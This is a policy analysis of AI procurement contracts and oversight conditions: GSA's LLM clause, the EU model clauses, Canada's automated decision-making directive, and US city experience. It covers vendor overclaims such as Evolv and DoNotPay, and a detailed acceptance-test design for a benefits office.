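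Contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and send daily updates until the incidents are resolved. The final clause covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, such as a break-in or a leak. It probably doesn't cover a system that misreads monthly incomes as weekly ones and drafts wrong refusals, since nobody has stolen, tampered with or blocked any data. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, but a system can make serious mistakes without violating the clause. The office will have to find most of those mistakes from its own records of changed drafts and successful appeals.

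### What falls outside the clause

The March draft covered AI systems in general, and some lawyers thought it might reach AI that a contractor merely used in its own work. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts. The final version applies only if LLM functionality is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data either goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it.

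The narrowing makes sense because a contractor that uses an LLM to write its invoices shouldn't have to give federal officials a way to intervene, and a minor text feature in a large accounting package doesn't need its own audit trail. FedScoop reports that GSA's clause still expressly covers an important group of products, AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which often reach an office as upgrades to software it already has.

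A clause limited to LLMs does not cover systems that have harmed many people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and COMPAS produced risk scores years before LLMs were in common use. Under this clause, a vendor could use a conventional statistical model to refuse claims without having to give the government any means of oversight.

Outsourcing may create another gap. Suppose the agency pays a company to process housing claims and the company uses an LLM that officials never access. The final clause excludes a contractor's internal and "performance-support" systems that the government isn't buying directly, even if they incidentally process government data. The company could argue that its LLM is one of these. The agency could answer that processing claimants' files isn't incidental, but it would be safer to settle the matter in the contract. The contracting officer can do this because the exclusion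 applies unless the officer specifies otherwise.

The clause applies only to GSA's contracts and orders placed under them. An agency that negotiates directly with a developer can leave it out, and the Defense Department can also omit it from its "other transaction" agreements.

### A floor set by the market

The clause sits under two OMB memos that put duties on agencies. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires them to identify high-impact uses early and to test with data hidden from the vendor. M-25-21, on using AI, requires an impact assessment. Agencies need the vendor's cooperation to do these things well, and the clause helps to secure it. The right to run private benchmarks supports the testing. GSA's March draft also required contractors to provide, on request, what the agency needed for the impact assessment, including the system's known limitations and performance figures.

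The clause doesn't impose a stricter duty on the contractor when a use is high-impact. The March oversight paragraph set the same duty for a meeting summariser and a benefits system, and the duty in the final version varies only through the phrase about the contracted use case. The agency therefore has to connect high-impact status to the contractor's duty itself. If its order states that the use is high-impact and that an officer must approve each refusal, the agency can argue that the contractor must provide whatever controls the officer needs.

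Bounded systems get less support than human-overseen ones. The March draft protected government data in detail but set no general limit on a system's tools, spending or running time. The duty to report any weakening of "behavioral constraints" protects only the limits a product already has. An agent with control of a browser and a payment system could satisfy the oversight paragraph as long as officials had a reasonable way to intervene.

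Even so, the clause improves an agency's position, because it overrides the vendor's standard terms where the two conflict. A vendor can't use its licence agreement to remove the audit trail. In the March draft, an agency and a contractor could revise the paragraphs on data rights and change notices for a particular order, but not the oversight paragraph.

Every contractor under the clause owes the same minimum duty and gains nothing by exceeding it, which in Asker and Cantillon's model leads suppliers to offer exactly the minimum. That minimum depends partly on what is commercially reasonable, so it may rise as more products include good controls, but the clause doesn't reward the vendor that builds them first. M-25-22 doesn't add a reward either, because its suggested evaluation criteria leave out oversight. An agency that wants more than vendors already sell has to specify the controls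 in its own order and give points to the vendors whose controls work best.

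## Conditions set by other governments, cities and private institutions

US contracting officers must use GSA's clause, although its oversight duty is loose. The European Commission's terms are much more demanding, but they are optional for European public buyers. Canadian federal departments must follow a rule on when a person has to make the decision, but the rule doesn't bind their vendors.

The European terms are the model clauses with the oversight annex that the benefits office had to fill in itself. The European Commission wrote them for high-risk systems, including those that decide benefits. Its *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025) sets out, in Finnish, a light version for other AI. Canada's rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

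| | EU high-risk clauses | EU light clauses | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it demands | Staff can understand, override and stop the system | The same | More human involvement as the system's impact level rises |
| Who owes it | The supplier | The supplier | The federal department |
| Proof | Documents, logs, information on request and a yearly audit | Documents, logs and information on request | A published impact assessment, and expert review at levels 2 to 4 |
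| Remedy | A deadline to fix defects, then default | A duty to correct defects | None against the vendor, unless the contract adds one |
| Binding? | Only if the buyer puts it in the contract | Only if the buyer puts it in the contract | Yes, on departments |

### What the high-risk clauses require

The EU clauses began as standard clauses that Amsterdam drew up in 2018 for buying "trustworthy algorithmic systems", according to *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023). Drafters later combined them with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. A first version appeared in September 2023 and the current one on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Buyers can apply the clauses to algorithms that the AI Act doesn't count as AI, so they could have covered Robodebt's simple averaging, which GSA's clause for language models would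 not have.

On human oversight, the clauses repeat the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act. They refer to "either one or both of the following types of measures" but describe only measures that the supplier embeds in the system before delivery, omitting those that Article 14 lets a provider leave to the buyer. This looks like a drafting slip, but a buyer could still rely on it, because it gives the supplier less room to offer a training manual instead of built-in measures.

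The supplier must also provide technical documents that allow the buyer or a third party to assess whether the system complies. These must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the benefits office asks, the supplier must test the system in the office's environment. That could reveal, for example, that the stop control halts the AI but not the separate software that prints the letters.

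Under the final GSA clause, the records behind a refusal may stay with the old vendor after a contract ends. The EU clauses instead require the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and then give them to the buyer without delay. Live access to the logs is optional, so an office whose managers want to see this week's review times has to select it.

The audit right gives the buyer the most leverage. The office may inspect the supplier or send an independent auditor once per calendar year, or after a substantial modification. The supplier must let the auditor onto its premises and make its staff available for interviews. The office then writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The office may also publish its conclusions, which should worry a vendor that sells the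 same product to other public bodies. The office pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds a breach.

The rest of the contract determines what happens to a supplier in default. The clauses are a schedule to a main agreement and don't cover acceptance or liability, as Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes. The supplier promises to cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, but that probably wouldn't compensate a tenant who lost her home after a wrong refusal. The office needs to write its own terms on withheld payments, damages and termination.

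The buyer also needs its own acceptance test. Under the clauses, delivery takes place when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment. If an office adds nothing to these terms, the system could be delivered before any caseworker has tried to stop it.

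### What the light version drops and adds

A public body might use the light version for a system that isn't high-risk but could still affect people's health, safety or rights. This version keeps the oversight article, the logs, the documents and the buyer's right to a test in its own environment. It drops the quality management system, the conformity assessment, the public register and the audit right. The buyer can still demand all the information needed to show compliance, but can't visit the supplier or question its engineers. If the supplier's documents describe a working stop control, the buyer can check this only through its own tests.

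The light version counts more updates as "substantial modifications". It has no exception for changes the vendor foresaw in its original assessment, so any change after delivery qualifies if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. However, after such a change the vendor only has to update its documents, since the light version has no conformity assessment to repeat.

The light version also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate when the buyer assesses effects on fundamental rights. Both duties are optional in the high-risk version, perhaps because the AI Act has its own rules on these subjects for high-risk systems. A buyer who wants either duty before those rules apply would need to select it.

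Vendors have less reason to accept the light version, because it imposes by contract many duties that the AI Act reserves for high-risk systems. Slaughter and May finds it unclear how far buyers can impose it. Wall, a US lawyer, writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that even the light version may often be overkill. His example is a tool that writes marketing copy without using personal data, where the worst likely result is a poor campaign. For such a tool, a buyer could reasonably keep the logging and override requirements and leave out much of the rest.

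### The blank annexes

Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law and the clauses' most persistent critic, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses leave every hard technical choice to the buyer and the vendor. For instance, the supplier must ensure "appropriate" accuracy, but the annex for the required levels is blank, as is the annex for oversight measures. He called the 2023 clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" and thinks the 2025 update changed almost nothing.

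He expects buyers to fill the blanks by referring to technical standards, negotiating the content with the vendor, or asking bidders to propose their own measures. In each case, he argues, the buyer adopts a rule made by someone else, often the industry the rule is supposed to control. A few highly skilled buyers could write demanding annexes themselves, but they would probably have written good terms without the template. The others may attach the clauses and believe they have dealt with the problem.

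The text supports him on oversight in particular. Four annexes cover transparency, oversight, accuracy and security, and each has a paragraph requiring the supplier to follow it. Only the paragraph for oversight is optional. An office could fill in the oversight annex but delete that paragraph by mistake, leaving the supplier with no clear duty to follow the annex.

A better template would not resolve his other objection. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, summarises his point that a purchasing team often belongs to the organisation that will use the AI. If the head of the benefits office wants the backlog cleared by spring, her own procurement officer can't easily insist on fifteen minutes of review per claim. Once the contract is signed and the procurement officer is no longer involved, the office and the vendor can also agree to use the system differently.

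Defenders of the clauses make more modest claims for them. O'Connell, in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, calls them "building blocks" that remind buyers of matters they might miss. She accepts that procurement officers must still turn them into specifications and award criteria, and she credits Sanchez-Graells with shaping her view. The Commission also had to leave some blanks for buyers to fill, because no single time limit suits every system. Stopping within 60 seconds may be fast enough for a system that handles housing letters, but it would be far too slow for one that controls traffic lights.

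A method for filling in the blanks would be more useful to buyers than an argument for having them. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose turning each ethical principle into a requirement about how people and the system interact, and then into procurement terms. In one of their examples, an operator can override every recommendation from a case-handling AI system, which logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The benefits office could make the override mandatory, award points for how easy it is to use, and have caseworkers try it on realistic claims before accepting the system.

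They also want buyers to specify training and limit the mental load on staff, who may be unable to use an override under time pressure. This list is better than "appropriate human oversight", but they haven't tested it on a real purchase. Their example wouldn't catch the officer who approves 400 claims a day, since she can override each one and the log records every decision. The office still has to set a minimum review time or a share of planted errors that officers must catch.

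The office's five requirements, with their 60-second stop and one-day retrieval of records, could go straight into the oversight annex, which shows that a buyer can fill it in. But writing them took some knowledge of how AI agents get their permissions and of the office's own caseload. Many small authorities won't have both, and Sanchez-Graells is persuasive on this point.

He is less persuasive about asking bidders to propose their own measures. If three vendors each offer a stop control, the office can time all three, award points for the results and write the winner's time into the annex. Competition between the vendors then sets the requirement, so no single vendor dictates it. This requires several bids and an office able to run the test. He is right that an office with one vendor and no test will accept whatever that vendor offers.

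The office should also settle its minimum requirements before the tender. Under the clauses, vendors generally get no extra fee for the required work, so they have to include its cost in their bids. If the annex is blank, a vendor that plans to do very little can interpret "appropriate" loosely and underbid a rival that plans to build a proper control. A blank annex also weakens later audits. An auditor who finds that the system takes ten minutes to stop will struggle to call that a breach if the parties never agreed on a time limit.

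Sanchez-Graells suggests part of the solution, a library of developed options for each annex. One capable body could write five good versions of an oversight annex, and hundreds of small buyers could choose among them. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he makes a larger proposal for an independent authority that would decide whether public bodies may buy particular AI and certify the standards behind those purchases.

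Such an authority could have helped in a case like Robodebt, where the department itself was at fault and a stricter contract would have changed little. But it would slow purchases and need legislation and expert staff. An office that has to sign a contract this winter can't wait for it, so it may as well use the clauses and fill in the annexes as best it can.

### Before the EU duties begin

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. If the benefits office signs a contract in January 2027, it will use the system for up to eleven months before the vendor has to meet Article 14's requirements for human oversight.

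The delay keeps the model clauses useful for longer, because the Commission's commentary describes them as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable" (quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*). The delay also makes the clauses harder to negotiate. A vendor that expected to need a full set of compliance documents in 2026 had little reason to refuse them to a buyer, but now it can say they will be ready in late 2027 and charge extra for anything sooner.

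The office could ask for some duties earlier than others. Caseworkers need the override, the stop control and the logs on the first day, because wrong refusals can begin then. The quality management documents could come later, on a date fixed in the contract. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A staged timetable reduces that risk without delaying the controls that protect claimants.

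### Canada's link between impact and human involvement

Canada's directive on automated decision-making, in force since April 2019, specifies when a person must be involved in a decision. Before a federal department deploys an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

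The department's duties depend on that level. Under the directive's 2023 text, a system at level 1 or 2 can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at level 3 or 4. For outside review, departments must consult at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and the Government of Canada (2025) expects at least two at level 4. A June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

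Canada's directive covers systems that assist an officer who makes the final decision as well as those that decide alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on a system's decisions, as it could under a policy that restricts only fully automated decisions. Many of the policies Green surveyed have that narrower scope. A Canadian benefits office would have to assess both its drafting system and its deciding system. If the deciding system scored at level 3, the office couldn't let it issue decisions alone, however cheap or fast it was.

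This is clearer than anything in the EU clauses, which require that staff be able to override the system but leave the buyer to choose which decisions need a person. But the impact of a decision isn't a good guide to whether a person improves it. A system that checks tenants' incomes against a fixed limit might score at level 3 because a mistake could lead to a tenant losing their flat. It would then need a human decision on every claim, even if tests showed that caseworkers made the results worse.

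At the lower levels, the directive avoids this problem because it doesn't require a signature on every minor decision, so a department can spend its officers' time on the serious cases.

The department also scores its own system, which gives a manager who wants full automation some reason to choose answers that lower its impact level. Under one version of the instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it seems lax for questions about risk, because a department that knows little about its vendor's model could get a lower impact level. Publishing the answers offers some protection, as outside experts and claimants' lawyers can dispute them.

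A department that buys its system needs the vendor's help to comply. It has to review the assessment whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, but the directive doesn't require the vendor to report changes. If the vendor adds web search without telling the department, the published assessment will be out of date. The EU clauses would therefore complement the directive. A department could use the impact level to decide which claims need human involvement, and include the EU clauses' duties on documents, logs and controls in its contract.

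The directive doesn't apply to the private sector, and Canada has no general AI law. A bill to create one failed when parliament was dissolved before the 2025 election, and a privacy bill from June 2026 covers AI only through some duties on automated decisions, as Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports. A Canadian bank that wants its supplier to provide an override will generally have to negotiate for one.

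### Cities and private buyers

After Amsterdam, other cities wrote their own conditions. Barcelona's council approved a protocol for every algorithmic system it promotes, to keep them proportionate and supervised. Like Canada's directive, the protocol governs the public body's own conduct, so the city still needs a contract to bind a vendor.

San José started the GovAI Coalition, in which US public agencies share a fact sheet for vendors to complete and a standard vendor agreement. The completed fact sheet gives the buyer claims to compare before the award, and the agreement sets duties that continue afterwards. If the benefits office used only the fact sheet, a vendor could describe an excellent stop control in March and remove it in June. The office could fix this at almost no cost by attaching the completed sheet to the contract as a promise.

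Private institutions can also use the public templates. Wall, a lawyer, writes that the EU clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts, but he gives no figures. In a longer guide published by the Oregon State Bar, he calls the clauses "battle-tested" but names no contract in which they were tested. These are one practitioner's impressions, and the second is hard to reconcile with the fact that public buyers were still piloting the clauses.

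Private buyers have some advantages over public ones. A hospital group or insurer that isn't subject to public procurement law can reject a vendor because its own staff disliked the override screen, even if it never announced that criterion. It can also impose a simple rule that a tester can check in an afternoon, such as MSD's default of confining each vendor's AI agent to that vendor's own product.

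Wall suggests that vendors can reduce the burden by meeting the cybersecurity duties through their existing security terms, and the quality management duty by keeping a certificate under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. This saves both sides money. But ISO 9001 isn't specific to AI, and a certificate doesn't show whether a caseworker can stop a batch of letters. A private buyer should accept these substitutes for duties that concern the vendor's internal processes, but still test the controls its own staff will use.

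### How much buyers use these conditions

Nobody appears to have published a count of the contracts that include the EU clauses. On its *Public Sector Tech Watch* page, the European Commission offers the clauses "for further piloting" and names no contract that used them. According to Inside Privacy, the community of buyers behind the clauses asks authorities to report any use of them to Public Sector Tech Watch, which has collected more than 900 examples of AI in the public sector. That figure doesn't show how many of the examples used the clauses.

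There is better evidence that departments follow Canada's directive, as one would expect of a binding rule. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) names the federal employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have assessed their systems. A completed assessment shows that officials answered the questions, but not that they then chose a different product or gave officers more time.

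There is no documented case of a buyer rejecting a bid, or changing or ending a contract, because of an oversight condition in the EU clauses or the Canadian directive. Some cases may have gone unreported, since losing bidders rarely say publicly why they lost and a vendor may add an approval step during negotiations without announcing it. If public buyers published their completed oversight annexes along with the contract, outsiders could see whether a buyer set a requirement, such as a 60-second stop, or left the page blank.

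## Checking vendor claims of seamless automation

A contract annex that requires a system to stop within 60 seconds protects claimants only if the product actually does so, and the benefits office has to check this itself. Vendors also promise systems that need no human oversight. The vendor of the system that decides claims might call it "seamless", meaning that no caseworker needs to touch a claim. The office can save a lot of money if this is true, but if it is false, the office has bought a system that needs staff it hasn't budgeted for.

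### Why the claim is hard to test

A vendor's promise of seamless automation is vague. Suppose a system decides 92% of an office's claims alone and returns the other 8%, the difficult ones, which each take a caseworker 40 minutes. At 400 claims a day, the office would have 32 claims left to handle. They would take about 21 hours, the work of nearly three full-time caseworkers. The vendor could still call the product automated. The office would do better to ask how many minutes of human work the average claim takes, counting everyone involved. Here the answer is 3.2 minutes, not including appeals.

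A vendor can have its own staff correct hard cases behind the scenes while the buyer sees only finished decisions. Those staff would be reading claimants' files, and the accuracy the buyer measured would partly reflect their work. If the vendor later cut their jobs to save money, the decisions would get worse without any change to the software. The buyer can't easily detect this hidden work from outside, because a claim that comes back after nine minutes may have waited for a computer or for a person.

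A buyer learns little from a demonstration, even an honest one. A system that decides 95% of claims correctly has a 60% chance of handling ten randomly chosen claims without a mistake, yet it would make about 20 wrong decisions a day in an office that processes 400 claims daily. A vendor that chooses the ten claims itself can raise the chance of a flawless demonstration above 60%.

The office could learn more by inspecting the software and its records, but the vendor may call them trade secrets. The findings would also apply only to the version inspected, which the vendor may replace within weeks.

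### What officials in seven cities reported

The best evidence on how buyers cope comes from US cities. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They presented the results at the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, and five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves.

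Officials learned much of what they knew about AI from sales representatives and their "pitch-like demos". Vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it, and officials in cities without AI standards often didn't know what to ask. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it. Several employees regretted the contract terms after the system had caused harm.

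Asking the right questions didn't always help. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to complete the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet or to break down accuracy by demographic group. When vendors did answer, officials struggled to interpret the figures. A privacy manager said her department could ask for an R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits data, but had no way to know whether the answer was good. Vendors also measured accuracy on their own data, so a city couldn't compare bids.

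Some vendors added AI features to products the city already used and wouldn't let it opt out. The vendor of a gunshot detection system supplied no performance evaluations or advice on how to do them, so city staff invented their own measures. Four interviewees had evaluated systems themselves. Seven thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report bad results.

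Some cities did refuse to buy. One IT director turned down a product after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", which she could do because her city had made an AI review a condition of purchase. Reviewers elsewhere had no such power, and their cities went ahead with purchases even when vendors had failed to meet city standards. Part of the problem therefore lies inside the buyer's organisation. In the opinion piece *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (2025), Amber Sinha goes further and blames administrators for relying blindly on vendors' expertise. The blame fits departments that never ask for performance data, though it seems harsh on procurement officers who can't get it.

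Johnson and her co-authors found their interviewees through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. A typical small town is probably less prepared. The researchers interviewed no vendors, who might have had good reasons for some refusals. They also heard about helpful vendors, such as a drone company that disclosed where its product was inaccurate, which let the city avoid using it there.

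Some newer but thinner evidence comes from a half-day workshop that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, held in March 2026 for vendors, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), buyers rarely request model cards, the developer's summary of how a model performs, because most procurement staff can't interpret them. techUK also calls "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, "real and widespread". A workshop summary can't show how common these problems are, but a trade association has little reason to overstate its own industry's faults.

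### Three promises and their results

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceptively claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later introduced a more sensitive setting, told schools that it might require more staff, and advised them to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. Evolv had advertised both reliable detection and lower labour costs, but schools had to choose between better detection and fewer staff when they set the sensitivity.

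Baltimore's city schools illustrate the human work involved. Their 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. If a staff member needs 30 seconds to clear each of these 4,200 alerts, the schools spend 35 hours a day on them. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a BB gun in the next. A school official told councillors that the system seemed to be a deterrent. She may be right, but the scanners could also have found so few weapons because students rarely brought them or because the scanners missed them.

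Outside testing of Evolv's weapons scanners could have misled even a careful buyer. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and remove negative findings. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares the 25-page report that Evolv published with a 52-page version that it withheld. In the longer version, the scanners detected only 58% of knives and missed two very small handguns. That version became public because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request.

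Schools that wanted to leave had no right to cancel their multi-year contracts, and Evolv could have claimed the unpaid fees for the whole term, according to *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bans performance claims that Evolv can't support with reliable evidence. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel without paying future fees, but schools got no refunds. Holyoak thought the FTC had no power to create this right to cancel. Ferguson supported it but placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

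The order excluded schools that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, perhaps because they had already seen how the scanners worked. A buyer that runs a poor trial may therefore be worse off than one that runs none, because it may no longer be able to argue that the vendor misled it.

Evolv (2025) announced that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled and four others bought more scanners. Evolv presents this as a sign of satisfaction, and it may partly be, but a school that cancelled also had to find another way to screen students. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed in April 2026 to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about the product and its testing. The company gained 70 customers in the second quarter of that year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands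 Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. The case shows that DoNotPay had no evidence that its advice was good, but not how often the advice was wrong. Subscribers could have had a lawyer check the documents, but the product was supposed to save them that expense.

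DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In January 2025, the FTC approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay can no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

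In New York City, the buyer itself promised that its MyCity chatbot, launched in autumn 2023, would tell business owners about local rules. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it gave illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). For example, it suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The city improved some answers and limited the questions the chatbot would take. It also told users not to treat the responses as legal advice, which defeated much of the chatbot's purpose.

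The city could have switched the chatbot off at any time, without help from a regulator. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a contractor who praised city officials for always asking "How do we get to yes?" The chatbot stayed online until a new mayor removed it to save money, and it was gone by 4 February 2026. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concludes that the city managed the wider MyCity project and its contracts poorly.

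### An acceptance test for the benefits office

A city lawyer could have caught the chatbot's errors in an afternoon by asking it fifty questions. The benefits office needs a longer test because it has to test the drafting system together with the caseworkers who use it. It should announce the test and the pass marks in the tender, withhold part of the price until the system passes, and reserve the right to cancel if it fails. A federal agency could add the automated assessments that GSA's clause allows, but those don't test the caseworkers' part of the work.

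The office first collects 4,000 of its own closed claims whose correct answers it knows, including some that claimants won on appeal, and doesn't show them to the vendor. The sample should include handwritten tenancy agreements and disputes over who lives in a flat. A product that works elsewhere can fail under local conditions. When a student opened fire at a Nashville high school in January 2025, the school's AI gun detection system was running, but the gun wasn't visible to the cameras connected to the system, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

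The AI first processes a separate batch of claims without human help. This shows how far it delivers the automation the vendor advertised, and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

The caseworkers then review the 4,000 drafts at their normal workload. At fifteen minutes a claim, 14 of them can finish in about ten working days. The office should choose them at random, since volunteers may be unusually keen, and should leave them with their usual phone calls and interruptions.

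Before the caseworkers begin, the office plants errors in 200 of the drafts, based on mistakes the software made when working alone. One draft might overlook a payslip, and another might read a monthly income as a weekly one. Some of the errors should be detectable only by checking the original documents. Caseworkers should know that the test contains errors, but not how many or where. Only one draft in 20 has a planted error, so they have to stay alert through long runs of correct drafts, as they would in ordinary work. They would probably look harder if half the drafts were wrong. The office also counts how many correct drafts the caseworkers introduce errors into.

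A manager presses the stop control without warning during a busy hour, and the benefits office times how long it takes for the last letter to stop, not just for the screen to show "halted". In October 2025, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun at a Maryland high school. An investigation found that someone had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police, but police still detained students, according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). The benefits office should likewise check that a stop reaches everyone and everything that acts on the AI's output, including the printer, and it should repeat the test. Ten successful stops out of ten only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 26%. Thirty out of thirty rule out a rate above about 10%.

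Next, a reviewer who took no part in the trial picks 30 claims at random and tries to reconstruct each decision from the logs alone. The office compares the result with its own database's record of who opened which files. If that record shows an unfamiliar account, the vendor may have people working on claims. The office can also block the vendor's remote access for a day and see whether the drafts slow down or get worse. This test won't work if the system runs on the vendor's servers, so the office then needs a written statement of where the vendor's staff intervene, with a penalty if it is false.

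The office repeats the test after each major update, starting with the part that takes no caseworker time. It runs a reserve of unused claims through the old and new versions and compares their mistakes. If the new version makes more mistakes, or different ones, the caseworkers repeat their part too. According to *The Procurement Blindfold*, by neuralhorizons, the UK government's AI Playbook and OMB's memo both advise that buyers should be able to return to the earlier version.

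Reviewing 4,000 drafts takes 1,000 hours, which costs £30,000 at £30 an hour, or a tenth of bid A's annual price in the earlier example. Between updates, the office could mix 200 planted errors into live work over several months and remove them before any letter goes out. This would add only 50 hours and show whether caseworkers were still alert in the eleventh month.

Nobody will run such a test on a cheap subscription. Johnson et al. found that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal tenders, through free tools, small card purchases and other governments' contracts. In these cases, a buyer may only be able to spend an afternoon asking awkward questions, but that is still better than relying on the vendor's demonstration.

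### What 180 catches out of 200 establish

Suppose the office wants its caseworkers to catch at least 90% of errors, and they catch 180 of the 200 that it planted. That is exactly 90%, but another 200 errors might have given a different result. A standard way to allow for this is Wilson's 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.9), *n* is the number of planted errors (200), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The true catch rate could easily be 87%, so the test does not show that it is at least 90%.

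To get the whole interval above 90%, the caseworkers would have to catch 189 of the 200 errors. If their true catch rate were 92%, they would do so only about 12% of the time, so the office would usually reject an arrangement that met its target. The office could plant more errors, but it would need nearly 900 before an observed rate of 92% put the whole interval above 90%. To avoid planting more, it could decide in advance that the lower end of the interval must be at least 85%, which 180 catches out of 200 would just achieve.

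An average can also hide a serious problem. If nine caseworkers each caught 19 of their 20 planted errors and a tenth caught nine, the total would be 180 of 200, but the tenth would have missed more than half. The office should find out why before it blames the software. The interval is also too narrow in such a case, because it treats every planted error as an independent trial. And it covers only errors like the planted ones, not kinds of mistake that the office never thought of.

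A vendor could fairly object to losing money because the office's caseworkers were rushed. The office might tie payment to things the vendor controls, such as the stop control, the logs and the accuracy of the drafts, and use the catch rate to decide whether to go live. If the same caseworkers test two products under the same conditions, the difference between the two catch rates is better evidence about the products than either rate alone.

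### Documents offered in place of a test

Vendors would usually rather send a document than go through two weeks of testing. Some of these documents are useful, but none covers the office's own caseworkers.

| Evidence | What it verifies | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | How the underlying model did in the tests that the developer reports | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That a company has a system for managing its AI work and follows it | The company that wants the certificate |
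| IEEE 3119 | Nothing about the product, since it sets out steps for the buyer | The buyer, in staff time |
| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor agreed to examine | The vendor or the buyer |

A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, risks and test results. The office can turn any known weaknesses it lists into planted errors. But the developer chooses what to test and report, and the tests usually concern the model rather than the integrator's product, so a card can't show whether the "reject" button in the drafting system works.

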